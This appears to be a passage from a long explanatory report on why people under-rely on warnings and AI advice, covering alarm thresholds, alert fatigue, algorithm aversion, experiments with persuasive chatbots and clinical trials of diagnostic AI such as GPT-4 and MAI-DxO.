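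| Response to every warning | Net gain, 1% of patients in danger | Net gain, 0.1% in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0 | 0 |
| Act at once | 1,305 | −320 |
| Check, then act if it is true | 1,742 | 129 |

In the second clinic, warnings that were not worth acting on become worth checking. Even if the check rejected one true warning in ten, the gains would still be about 1,560 and 111.

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out the general version, which allows for risky or unreliable tests, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, treat without further testing if it is above a higher one, and test if it is in between.

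### What dismissal costs

The same quantities give the expected harm when staff dismiss warnings, compared with acting on all of them:

Expected harm = (true warnings × share dismissed × B) − (false warnings × share dismissed × C)

The second term is the cost saved on false alarms. If staff in the first example dismiss everything, the net harm is 1,800 − 495 = 1,305 units. If they dismiss half of the warnings at random, it is about 650. If they can tell true warnings from false ones well enough to dismiss 10% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones, the net harm is 180 − 446 = −266, which means dismissal does more good than harm.

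The emergency physicians in Seoul overrode 15 correct drug alerts and 340 incorrect ones. Obeying every alert would have been better only if the benefit of obeying a correct one was more than about 23 times the harm of obeying an incorrect one (340 ÷ 15). The benefit would probably be that large for an alert about a fatal allergy, but it would not be for one about mild nausea.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, describes a hospital study that found 16.5 potential or definite adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The rates were 30.8 and 0 for alerts about kidney function, and 17.6 and 11.1 for dose alerts, so even dose overrides that reviewers considered appropriate were often followed by a problem. These differences don't prove that following the alerts would have prevented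 the events, since the patients may have differed in other ways. But the rates suggest that most inappropriate overrides cause no injury, which makes it easy for a doctor to conclude from experience that overriding is safe.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz wrote a 1984 book about the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make people respond more slowly to later alarms or ignore them. This need not be a mistake, because a person who lowers their estimate of p after a run of false alarms is learning from experience. Whether they should stop responding depends on whether the new estimate is below the threshold.

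In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding computer task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability. For example, they answered roughly three quarters of the alarms when three quarters were true. The rest answered all of the alarms or none of them.

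Matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell which alarms are true. If 75% of alarms are true, answering a random 75% of them is the right response 62.5% of the time, while answering all of them is right 75% of the time. The loss from matching is even greater when B is much larger than C. For example, a nurse who answers a random quarter of alarms because only a quarter are true will miss about three quarters of the real emergencies.

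Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, also found people who ignored almost all alarms. Fifty-six students ran a simulated chemical plant, doing sums while an alarm system inspected containers. The system's accuracy never changed, but the researchers varied how many containers were faulty, so the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90% across groups. In the three groups where no more than half of the alarms were true, 16 of the 35 students ignored over 90% of all alarms. Another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all.

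The students gained two points for each right decision and lost two for each wrong one, so B equalled C and the threshold was 50%. Ignoring alarms that were mostly false therefore earned the most points. Manzey and colleagues call this a rational choice, "albeit not with respect to safety". In a real plant, missing a fault could be far worse than reworking a good container.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when the researchers let 80 other students check each container. A check took about eight seconds, during which they could not do the sums. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, students checked nearly all of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. Because checking took time, they did about a fifth less work on the sums than students in the first experiment whose alarms were equally unreliable. When 90% of alarms were true, many students stopped checking and obeyed, although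 this carried the same 10% chance of a mistake, and the same penalty, as ignoring every alarm when only 10% were true. They seem to have minded missing a fault more than reworking a good container. Most students kept checking in a third experiment, where each check took about 14 seconds, but in a fourth the benefit of checking depended on how much other work they had.

People also have to decide whether to trust the absence of an alarm. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is responding to an alarm, from reliance, which is taking no action when there is none. This is a narrower meaning of reliance than the one in "under-reliance". A person's compliance and reliance can reasonably differ. In the example with 10,000 patients, 85% of warnings are false but 99.9% of the patients without a warning are safe, so a nurse could doubt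 every alarm and still trust the absence of one. Similarly, the students with the least reliable alarms in the first chemical plant experiment ignored many of them but hardly ever intervened without one.

Other experiments have found that false alarms reduce both compliance with alarms and reliance on the system when it is silent. Wiczorek and Meyer report that, when the risk was high, people using a system prone to false alarms double-checked more often after both alarms and silence. People also don't always comply more when warnings are more reliable. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, participants watching road scenes ignored both the more reliable and the less reliable warning sounds.

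### Alert fatigue at work

Alert fatigue is a decline in people's attention and response to warnings after they receive many, especially false or unimportant ones. It includes the cry-wolf effect, but a high volume of alerts can also tire people who still believe them. The threshold rule assumes that someone considers each warning. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding alerts can instead become a habit, so that clinicians overlook true alerts too.

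Staff start to work around a system that raises too many alarms. *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* reports that nurses on children's wards widened the alarm limits or turned alarms off to reduce the beeping. This is worse than ignoring one alarm, because it also prevents later alarms that might have been correct. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) reports that reviewers who faced thousands of alerts a day stopped using them and inspected the data by hand. When the alerts showed nothing of interest, the reviewers could not tell whether the day was uneventful or the thresholds were badly set.

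Hospitals have often had this problem. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. Much of the evidence on alarm fatigue is self-reported by staff. In one survey cited in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

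*A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* tested two AI systems that highlight possible growths in the bowel, using about 3,000 colonoscopy patients. Both systems detected every growth, but only the one with fewer false positives (0.6%) significantly improved doctors' detection rate over the control group's. False alarms are a plausible reason for the difference, although the systems may have differed in other ways.

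### An AI system that kept diagnosing dengue

False alarms can also come from the data used to train a system. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 46 people in Britain judged whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, both before and after seeing an AI system's advice. Each person used two systems, one trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other on data that was about 90% dengue. Because of this class imbalance, the second system diagnosed dengue far too often. The researchers chose cases so that both systems were right exactly half the time.

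| Measure | Balanced training data | Mostly dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 55% | 12% |
| Relative self-reliance | 58% | 75% |

People using the unbalanced system rejected nearly all the advice that would have corrected them. The researchers suggest that these people noticed the pattern of errors and stopped listening to the system, even when it was right.

Participants may have rejected correct diagnoses of dengue because the instructions described it as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases in Europe. The experiment's cases did not follow those frequencies. Anyone who took the instructions seriously had good reason to reject a dengue diagnosis, but the scoring counted this as under-reliance whenever the fictitious patient had dengue.

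But the participants didn't apply base rates consistently. Before seeing any advice, they chose influenza about as often as the common cold, although the instructions called the cold the most prevalent human disease. As they kept using the unbalanced system, they chose dengue more often even in their first answers, so they were gradually absorbing the system's bias while resisting individual pieces of its advice.

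### Herley's case for ignoring security advice

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, applied similar reasoning to advice on passwords, fake websites and browser warnings. Security experts tended to see users who ignored this advice as lazy or ignorant. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that they were making a sensible economic choice. Everyone who follows the advice pays for it in time, every day, but only the few who would have become victims can benefit. Advice is worth following only if:

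cost of following it < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Phishing sites imitate real ones to steal passwords. Herley used an estimate that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year and assumed that each victim spent ten hours sorting it out. That averages 2.2 minutes per user per year. Studying web addresses for a minute a day to spot fakes would take 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as long, even if it worked perfectly. The financial losses were also too small to justify that time. He put American phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per internet user, and banks usually refunded the victims.

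He blamed security experts for weighing the effort of following advice against the worst possible harm instead of the average harm. He still thought some advice was useful, and added a note that users should not take the paper as encouragement to ignore security advice. He proposed measuring how often attacks succeed, dropping outdated advice, ranking what remains and aiming it at the people most at risk.

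Herley's calculation shows that rejecting such advice can be rational, but it doesn't show that users reject it for that reason. In *Dancing Pigs or Externalities*, Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) tested individual choices by giving online workers a simulated bank account holding up to $5 in real money. They told the workers the chance that a simulated hacker would empty it. The workers could reduce the risk by entering a code from their phone at each login. In the first round, 48% made the choice that was worth more money after counting their time, and in the second round 58% did.

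Workers made mistakes in both directions. When the risk of a hack was 1%, the code saved less than five cents on average and was never worth the time, but two thirds of workers used it in the first round. When the risk was 50%, using the code was always worthwhile, but 37% turned it down. People also tended to repeat their first choice. So users respond to risk, but much less precisely than Herley's argument implies.

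Redmiles and colleagues then estimated the effect of such codes on a real platform, using made-up but plausible risks. Requiring all workers to use the codes would lose $126 per 1,000 workers, while limiting them to workers for whom the benefits exceeded the costs would gain $96. This supports Herley's objection to giving everyone the same advice, but it doesn't support ignoring advice in general.

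### Harm to others and rare disasters

The person deciding whether to act on a warning may not be the one harmed if a true warning is ignored. A clinician who responds to a false alarm loses time and may annoy a family, but if she ignores a true one, the child bears most of the harm. Suppose she counts only her own interests, and a correct response is worth 2C to her instead of 20C. Her threshold for responding then rises from 5% to 33%, so she dismisses warnings with a PPV of 15%. That could be rational for her and still cause 1,305 units of net harm across everyone affected.

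Herley saw that banks and users bear different costs, and his argument against studying web addresses to spot phishing holds when both are counted. He valued a minute a day of Americans' time at $15.9 billion a year, far more than all phishing losses. The argument fails when ignoring a warning causes more total harm than heeding it would cost and most of that harm falls on someone else, as when an employee ignores a warning and thieves take the records of a million customers.

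Another weakness of his count of browser warnings is that it leaves out any attacks the warnings deter. He found no evidence that a warning about a website's security certificate had ever saved anyone, and concluded that practically all of them were false. But he also observed that phishing sites almost never used faulty certificates, because attackers did not want to trigger the warning. If everyone ignored the warnings, attackers would have less reason to avoid them.

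Rare disasters can also reverse the result. Herley's rule allows for them in principle, since it multiplies the chance of harm by its size, but his examples involve a few hours of inconvenience. If one security alert in 10,000 is real and each alert costs $10 to investigate, investigating them all saves money when a missed attack would cost more than $100,000, as a serious attack on a hospital easily could.

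Experience is a poor guide in such cases. Someone who has seen 1,000 false alarms and no true one can be fairly confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of alarms are true. If B is 1,000 times C, the threshold for acting is about 0.1%, so even that record would not justify ignoring the next alarm.

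## Why people discount a machine's advice

People also turn down advice that takes no effort to follow and is better than their own judgment. False alarms and heavy workloads can't explain this. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists other reasons, including a wish to stay in control, moral or emotional unease, a belief that human experts know things an algorithm does not, and a harsher reaction to a machine's mistakes than to a person's. Fear of blame can also contribute. Some of these reasons apply only to machines, while others would lead people to reject good advice from anyone.

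### Losing confidence after a mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 people. In three, participants played an admissions officer and used eight facts about each business student, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how well the student had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. In the other two, people and a model ranked American states by their number of airline passengers.

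In four of the experiments, some people saw how the model's forecasts turned out before the paid round, some saw how a human's did, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or the human's. The human forecaster was the participant in most of the experiments and someone else in one.

The model was more accurate than the humans in every experiment. Human errors were 15–29% larger in predictions about students and 90–97% larger in predictions about airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Seeing the human's larger errors did not significantly reduce how often people chose the human. Of the 741 participants who saw both perform, 610 saw the model do better. These 610 also chose the model less often than people who had never seen its results,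 although in one experiment the difference could have been due to chance.

Confidence ratings suggest that people discount a model's forecasts because seeing its mistakes lowers their confidence in it. In the first experiment, people who had not seen the model's forecasts rated their confidence in it at 3.0 to 3.2 out of five. Those who had seen them rated it at 2.5 to 2.6, about the same as their confidence in their own forecasts, which was 2.5 to 2.7 in every group. Across the experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster chose the human.

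Some of this loss of confidence was reasonable. Participants earned a dollar for each forecast, out of ten, that came within five percentiles of a student's true rank. The model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, so they missed that target more than four times in five. Anyone who had expected a nearly perfect model was right to think less of it, but not to prefer forecasts that would have earned only $1.38.

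Participants also had to follow the model for every student or for none. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its output slightly.

### Preferring one's own opinion

In the 2015 experiments, fewer participants chose the model when they could earn money for any forecast within 20 percentiles than when the rules were stricter. Their confidence in the model was about the same under both sets of rules, but they were more confident in themselves under the easier one. People also seemed more willing to bet on the model against another participant than against themselves, although this comparison is between separate experiments.

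Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, studied the same preference with human advisers. Thirty students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw another student's estimates and could revise their own, with a small bonus for accuracy. Their average weight of advice was 0.27, meaning they moved about a quarter of the way towards the other estimate, although the advisers were about as accurate as they were. Yaniv calculated from the true dates that the best average weight would have been 0.44.

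The students lost little accuracy by ignoring so much of the advice. Their average error still fell from 56 years to 45, and adding 0.17 to every weight they gave the advice would have reduced it by only another 3–6%. Someone who moves part of the way towards good advice gets most of the benefit. A clinician deciding whether to refer a child can't move part of the way, because the child either goes to hospital or stays at home.

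Yaniv proposed that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. If so, students who knew more about the dates should have more reasons of their own and listen less. Their average weight of advice was indeed lower, at 0.20 compared with 0.33 for those who knew less. Yaniv thought pride and stubbornness were less likely explanations, since the students answered privately on a computer and had no need to save face.

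In a second experiment, Yaniv varied how far the advice was from the student's first estimate. The more knowledgeable students gave nearby advice a weight of 0.33 and distant advice 0.17. This is often sensible, because a very different estimate may be a bad one. But only distant advice can correct a large mistake, so knowledgeable people who are badly wrong are likely to dismiss the advice that could correct them.

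People also discount statistical advice. Yaniv cites a forecasting experiment in which people gave their own forecast about twice the weight of a statistical one. Some of what looks like distrust of machines is therefore a general tendency to favour one's own opinion.

### Expertise and unusual cases

Experts have more reasons for their own judgments than novices do, and often more confidence in those reasons. In a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, cited by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who knew more about a subject relied less on a forecasting rule and did worse as a result. An expert who is usually right should reject more advice than a novice does, but the rejected advice should mostly be wrong. However, when advice contradicted their own judgment, the experts in the Barrett's trial rejected it equally often whether it was correct or incorrect.

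Patients may also believe that a machine cannot account for their particular case. Longoni and colleagues called this worry "uniqueness neglect" in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019). People in their experiments were less willing to use medical care from an AI than from a human, especially if they saw themselves as unusual. The reluctance disappeared when the researchers presented the AI's care as personalised, when the care was for someone else, and when the AI only supported a human's decision.

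Given the last result, this explanation applies less in a clinic where software advises and a clinician decides. The clinician may still think a patient is an exception, but most exceptions are less clear-cut than the broken leg in Meehl's example.

### Why some experiments find the opposite

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that laypeople often give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. Participants made numerical estimates and forecasts, received advice and could then revise their answers. Participants had different tasks in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, whose results seem to contradict these.

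| Design choice | Favours aversion | Favours appreciation |
|---|---|---|
| What people know of the algorithm | They have seen it make mistakes | They have seen no results |
| What it competes with | Their own judgment | Another person's advice |
| Subject | Personal taste, such as films or jokes | Numerical estimates |
| Who takes part | People with experience of forecasting | Laypeople |
| How people respond | One choice for all cases | A partial change to each answer |

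The first two differences explain the most. In the 2015 experiments, participants who had seen no results were more confident in the model than in the human, which fits Logg and colleagues' findings. Confidence in the model fell only after participants saw its errors. Logg and colleagues also found that participants preferred the algorithm less strongly when the alternative was their own estimate instead of another person's.

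People who show algorithm appreciation can still under-rely on algorithms. Someone who moves their estimate 40% of the way towards an algorithm's and 25% of the way towards a person's prefers the algorithm's advice, but may still be giving it too little weight.

### Two meta-analyses

Two meta-analyses from 2025, each combining the results of many studies, compared people's responses to AI and to humans. They used Cohen's d, the difference between two average responses divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely responses vary. A negative d here means that people favoured humans.

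*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI only when they see it as more capable than humans and think the task does not need to be tailored to the individual. People preferred AI when both conditions held (d = 0.27) and preferred humans otherwise (d = −0.50). The supplement gives results for all four combinations of these conditions, with eight outliers removed.

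| How people see AI and the task | Average d | Range for 80% of similar studies |
|---|---|---|
| AI more capable, personalisation unnecessary | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| AI more capable, personalisation necessary | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| AI less capable, personalisation necessary | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| AI less capable, personalisation unnecessary | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

In the second row, people favoured humans even though they thought AI was more capable, which fits Longoni and colleagues' explanation. The ranges are wide, so these two beliefs leave much of the variation unexplained. Even in the first row, a new study could easily find mild aversion to AI.

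*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) covered 440 results on consumers' responses to AI, from 76,142 participants over two decades. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI than to humans (d = −0.21). If responses follow a bell curve, about 58% of responses to AI would be less favourable than the average response to a human. Aversion was weaker in more realistic studies and had almost disappeared in the most recent ones. Responses to AI were more negative in transport and public safety than in business and management.

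The two reviews disagree about robots. In *Not all AI is created equal*, consumers responded worst to robots, whereas the other review found more appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body. That review included no article published after 2022, so it offers little evidence about chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Neither average measures under-reliance. Many of the results are attitudes, such as how competent or trustworthy people think an AI system is, and these don't show whether someone would change a particular answer. *AI aversion or appreciation?* found that appreciation was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour, so a survey could make people seem more willing to use AI than they are. Participants may also be right to favour humans where the AI is less capable. Sunstein and Gaffe point out that researchers sometimes use "algorithm aversion" even when humans do better.

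### Whether aversion persists with language models

The models in the older experiments usually gave a number without any argument for it. A chatbot can explain its answer and respond to objections, which gives people reasons to weigh against their own.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered questions on science, logic and probability, discussed five of them with an adviser and then answered those again. The researchers told each adviser which answer to argue for, right or wrong. In the third experiment, the adviser always gave a wrong answer to the last question, which the participant had answered correctly and confidently. A chatbot that argued for the wrong answer changed 42% of these answers, and a message that only stated it changed 17%.

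The fourth experiment compared the language model GPT-5 with human advisers recruited online. Participants ended up agreeing with the language model 83% of the time and with the human 65%. The researchers did not tell them which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those with the language model guessed correctly. Participants showed no sign of aversion to the language model at the start. When they first met an adviser who disagreed with them, they accepted the language model's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50%.

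Mistakes reduced the language model's influence more than they reduced that of human advisers. Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. If the language model had been right in all four earlier conversations, they accepted its last answer 90% of the time, but if it had been right in only two, they accepted it 55% of the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%. This resembles the loss of confidence that Dietvorst and colleagues found. But the human advisers had less influence to lose, and even after its mistakes the language model persuaded people at least as often as humans did.

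The adviser always disagreed with the participant on the last question and was correct about half the time, so the measures from the second section apply.

| Adviser | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 78% | 63% | 0.44 | −0.55 |
| Human | 65% | 33% | 0.83 | 0.03 |

In the earlier studies, people tended to reject contrary advice (a positive c). With the language model, they tended to accept it, whether it was right or wrong, but they still rejected 22% of its correct advice. People seem to have been better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice when the adviser was human, but that difference could be due to chance.

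People relied less on a bad chatbot only when they found out that it had been wrong. In the third experiment, a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 21% of the participants who had learned the correct answers as they went. It persuaded 48% of those who had not, compared with 38% for a chatbot that had always been right, though that difference could be due to chance.

In the second experiment, where nobody learned the correct answers, participants rated the consistently wrong chatbot as making more errors than the consistently right one (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale). But they accepted its last answer about as often, 89% of the time compared with 90%.

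### Cognitive surrender

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes their experiments. In the first, 359 people in a laboratory and 81 online attempted seven logic puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give wrong answers to some puzzles. People without the chatbot got about 46% right. Those with access to it got 71% right when it was correct and about 31% when it was wrong.

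Participants who opened the chat followed correct advice over 90% of the time and wrong advice about 80% of the time. The 71% also implies that participants missed a good deal of help. Since those who asked nearly always followed correct advice, most of the remaining errors must have come from puzzles on which they never asked. An analysis of only the people who opened the chat would miss these errors.

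In another experiment, half of the participants received a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback on their answers. The share of wrong advice that people rejected rose from 20% to 42%. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the bonus and the feedback because the same participants received both.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people difficult questions about details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could ask it. In the second, where the researchers made all the AI's answers wrong, people declined 44% without AI and 3% when they could ask it.

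A later experiment also measured accuracy and confidence. Without AI or any money at stake, participants got 28% of the questions right and rated their confidence at 30 out of 100. With AI available, they got 10% right and rated their confidence at 76. When they gained or lost ten cents on each answer, they asked the AI less often and got 17% right. The effect also occurred when the advice appeared automatically. With no money at stake, people shown this advice declined only 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI.

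These results show over-reliance, but they can't show how often people would have rejected correct advice, because the researchers provided almost none. The questions were also about film details that few people remember. Yaniv's students gave more weight to advice when they knew less, so people should accept advice more readily on film trivia than on a decision in their own field.

### How the same people make both errors

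Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams, each with two AI teammates. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, saw the two AI answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, and their final answers 82%.

Teams that started with a wrong answer missed available help 3.9% of the time, while those that started with a right answer let AI mislead them 1.7% of the time. Both errors were rare, but under-reliance was more common. These rates are approximate because the paper's breakdown counts more opportunities than the 1,440 answers the teams reportedly gave. The breakdown also shows that much depended on how confident teams were in their first answer.

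| Team's first answer | Missed correct AI help | Misled by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 16.9% of 178 opportunities | 1.3% of 632 |
| Unsure | 1.1% of 820 | 8.8% of 34 |

Teams missed 39 opportunities to accept help. Confident teams missed about 30 of them, although they had fewer than a fifth of all the opportunities. Unsure teams rarely refused help. They were also misled more often, but that comparison is based on only three cases.

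The same group of people can both under-rely and over-rely on AI, even without any particular feeling about machines, if they follow it only when they think it is more likely to be right than they are. Suppose a clinician thinks her software is right 80% of the time and follows it whenever she is less than 80% sure of her own answer. She will reject correct advice when she is 95% sure of a wrong answer, and accept wrong advice when she is 60% sure of a right one.

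A second AI system can strengthen a mistaken belief by agreeing with it. When one AI teammate agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, teams kept the wrong answer in about 20 of 31 cases. They had some reason to, since two of the three opinions, the team's and one AI's, agreed. When both AI systems gave the same correct answer, most teams that had been wrong switched to it.

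Teams also misjudged when to stop relying on an AI teammate. In another part of the game, the AI systems could answer without asking the players, and a wrong answer could cost the team points. Players could prevent this by muting an AI teammate. One AI system answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. Teams muted their AI teammates too late in 73% of cases and too early in 18%. The early decisions came almost ten questions too soon on average, so those teams lost a teammate that could still have helped them.

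## Diagnostic advice that clinicians do not use

Doctors often diagnose less accurately with an AI system's help than the system does alone. In the Barrett's trial, the endoscopists closed only about a third of the gap between their accuracy and the AI's. Such shortfalls occur partly because doctors reject the AI's advice. Doctors also fail to ask for advice that would have helped, and sometimes the advice they get only repeats their own mistake.

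### Early findings with GPT-4 and chest X-rays

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) asked 50 physicians to diagnose patients from written cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use the language model GPT-4. The physicians earned points for listing plausible diagnoses, giving evidence for and against each, choosing one and proposing next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. But when the researchers gave the cases directly to GPT-4, it scored 92%.

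The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little. They may have rejected good advice or never received it. Goh and colleagues gave GPT-4 each full case with a carefully written prompt, whereas the physicians chose what to type. The researchers suspected that many physicians lacked experience with prompting. A physician who asked only about a drug's side effects, for example, might never have seen the correct diagnosis.

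In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) asked professional radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI's estimates or the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average, while seeing the clinical history did.

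The researchers compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines evidence by the rules of probability. In simplified form:

log(final odds) = log(own odds) + w × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

The strength of the evidence is the number by which it should multiply the odds, and w is the weight the radiologist gives it. If the AI's evidence is independent of what the radiologist has seen, w should be 1. Suppose a radiologist estimates a 20% chance of a collapsed lung, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's evidence should multiply the odds by 16. With w at 1, the odds become 4 to 1, or 80%. A radiologist who gives the evidence half that weight multiplies the odds by only 4, the square root of 16, and reaches 1 to 1, or 50%.

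The radiologists did give the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own. They also treated it as independent, although both had looked at the same image. If both respond to the same faint shadow, the AI's estimate partly repeats what the radiologist already knows, and the right w is below 1. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore not have fixed everything. The AI's estimates helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be better to give each case to a radiologist alone or the AI alone than to a radiologist using the AI.

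### Later trials

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians would get more out of GPT-4 if they worked with it differently. They gave 70 physicians the cases from the earlier trial and scored the answers the same way. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the physician, then compare the two analyses and comment on each diagnosis. One group of physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first with only ordinary references, and those first answers were the baseline for both groups.

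A simple way to compare the two trials is to ask how much of the distance to the AI's own score the physicians covered:

Share of the gap closed = (score with AI − score without AI) ÷ (AI's score alone − score without AI)

| Trial and arrangement | Without AI | With AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, ordinary access to GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
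| Everett and colleagues, physician answers first | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI answers first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |

In the second trial, the remaining difference between the physicians and the AI was small enough to be due to chance. Everett and colleagues credit the new way of working, because GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both trials. But nobody in their trial used an ordinary chatbot, so physicians may have become better at using AI between the trials. About two thirds of the physicians in their trial already used generative AI at least monthly.

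Physicians who answered first could revise their answers after consulting the AI. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12, and stayed the same in 83. The unchanged cases would include both answers that needed no correction and answers where the physician passed over good advice.

Who answered first also affected the AI's analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI answered first. When the AI repeats a physician's initial error, the physician has no correct advice to reject. Relative AI reliance excludes these cases, so it can make a second opinion look more useful than it was.

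In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), radiologists each diagnosed 75 prostate MRI cases alone, saw the AI's prediction and then gave a final answer. They did better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone, because they relied on it too little. Before a second round, they saw how accurate they had been with and without the AI, and how accurate the AI had been alone, but this did not significantly improve their results.

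Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) found similar reluctance in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They had 223 dermatologists classify images of skin lesions with advice from an AI system. The dermatologists relied little on the advice overall but, as in the Barrett's trial, this does not necessarily mean they were good at spotting the AI's mistakes.

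### A wider gap makes dismissal costlier

Systems newer than GPT-4 are further ahead of physicians. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) compares generalist physicians with MAI-DxO, a system that works like a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, debate them and choose tests. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time. Physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

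These totals limit how often the AI and the physician could have corrected each other. Out of 100 hard cases, the AI is right on 83 and a physician with references is right on 36. Even if the AI is right on all 36 of those, it is also right on 47 that the physician gets wrong. The AI is wrong on 17, so the physician can correct it on at most 17. A physician who always deferred to the AI would therefore gain at least 47 correct diagnoses and lose at most 17.

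Suppose instead that physicians used this AI as the first group used GPT-4, and closed 11% of the gap. They would reach about 41%, and about 42 of the AI's correct diagnoses per 100 patients would go unused. In the GPT-4 trial, the same habits left physicians 16 percentage points below GPT-4 alone. As the AI improves, physicians who dismiss its advice at the same rate forgo more correct diagnoses. They also need a better reason to overrule it, such as a fact about the patient that the AI does not have.

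None of the physicians in Microsoft's comparison had the AI's advice, so the comparison cannot show how much of it they would have dismissed. TechCrunch noted that specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard, so the gap between the AI and ordinary hospital care is probably smaller than the comparison suggests. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish how patients would fare. Microsoft has announced a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

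### Mammograms that only the AI flagged

The ScreenTrustCAD trial covered 54,991 women who had breast screening in Sweden between April 2021 and June 2022. Two radiologists and an AI system read each woman's mammograms, and if any of the three flagged them, radiologists met to decide whether to recall her for more tests.

The radiologists were much more willing to act on a colleague's suspicion than on a flag from the AI. According to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, they recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI, 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist, and 57.2% of those flagged by both radiologists.

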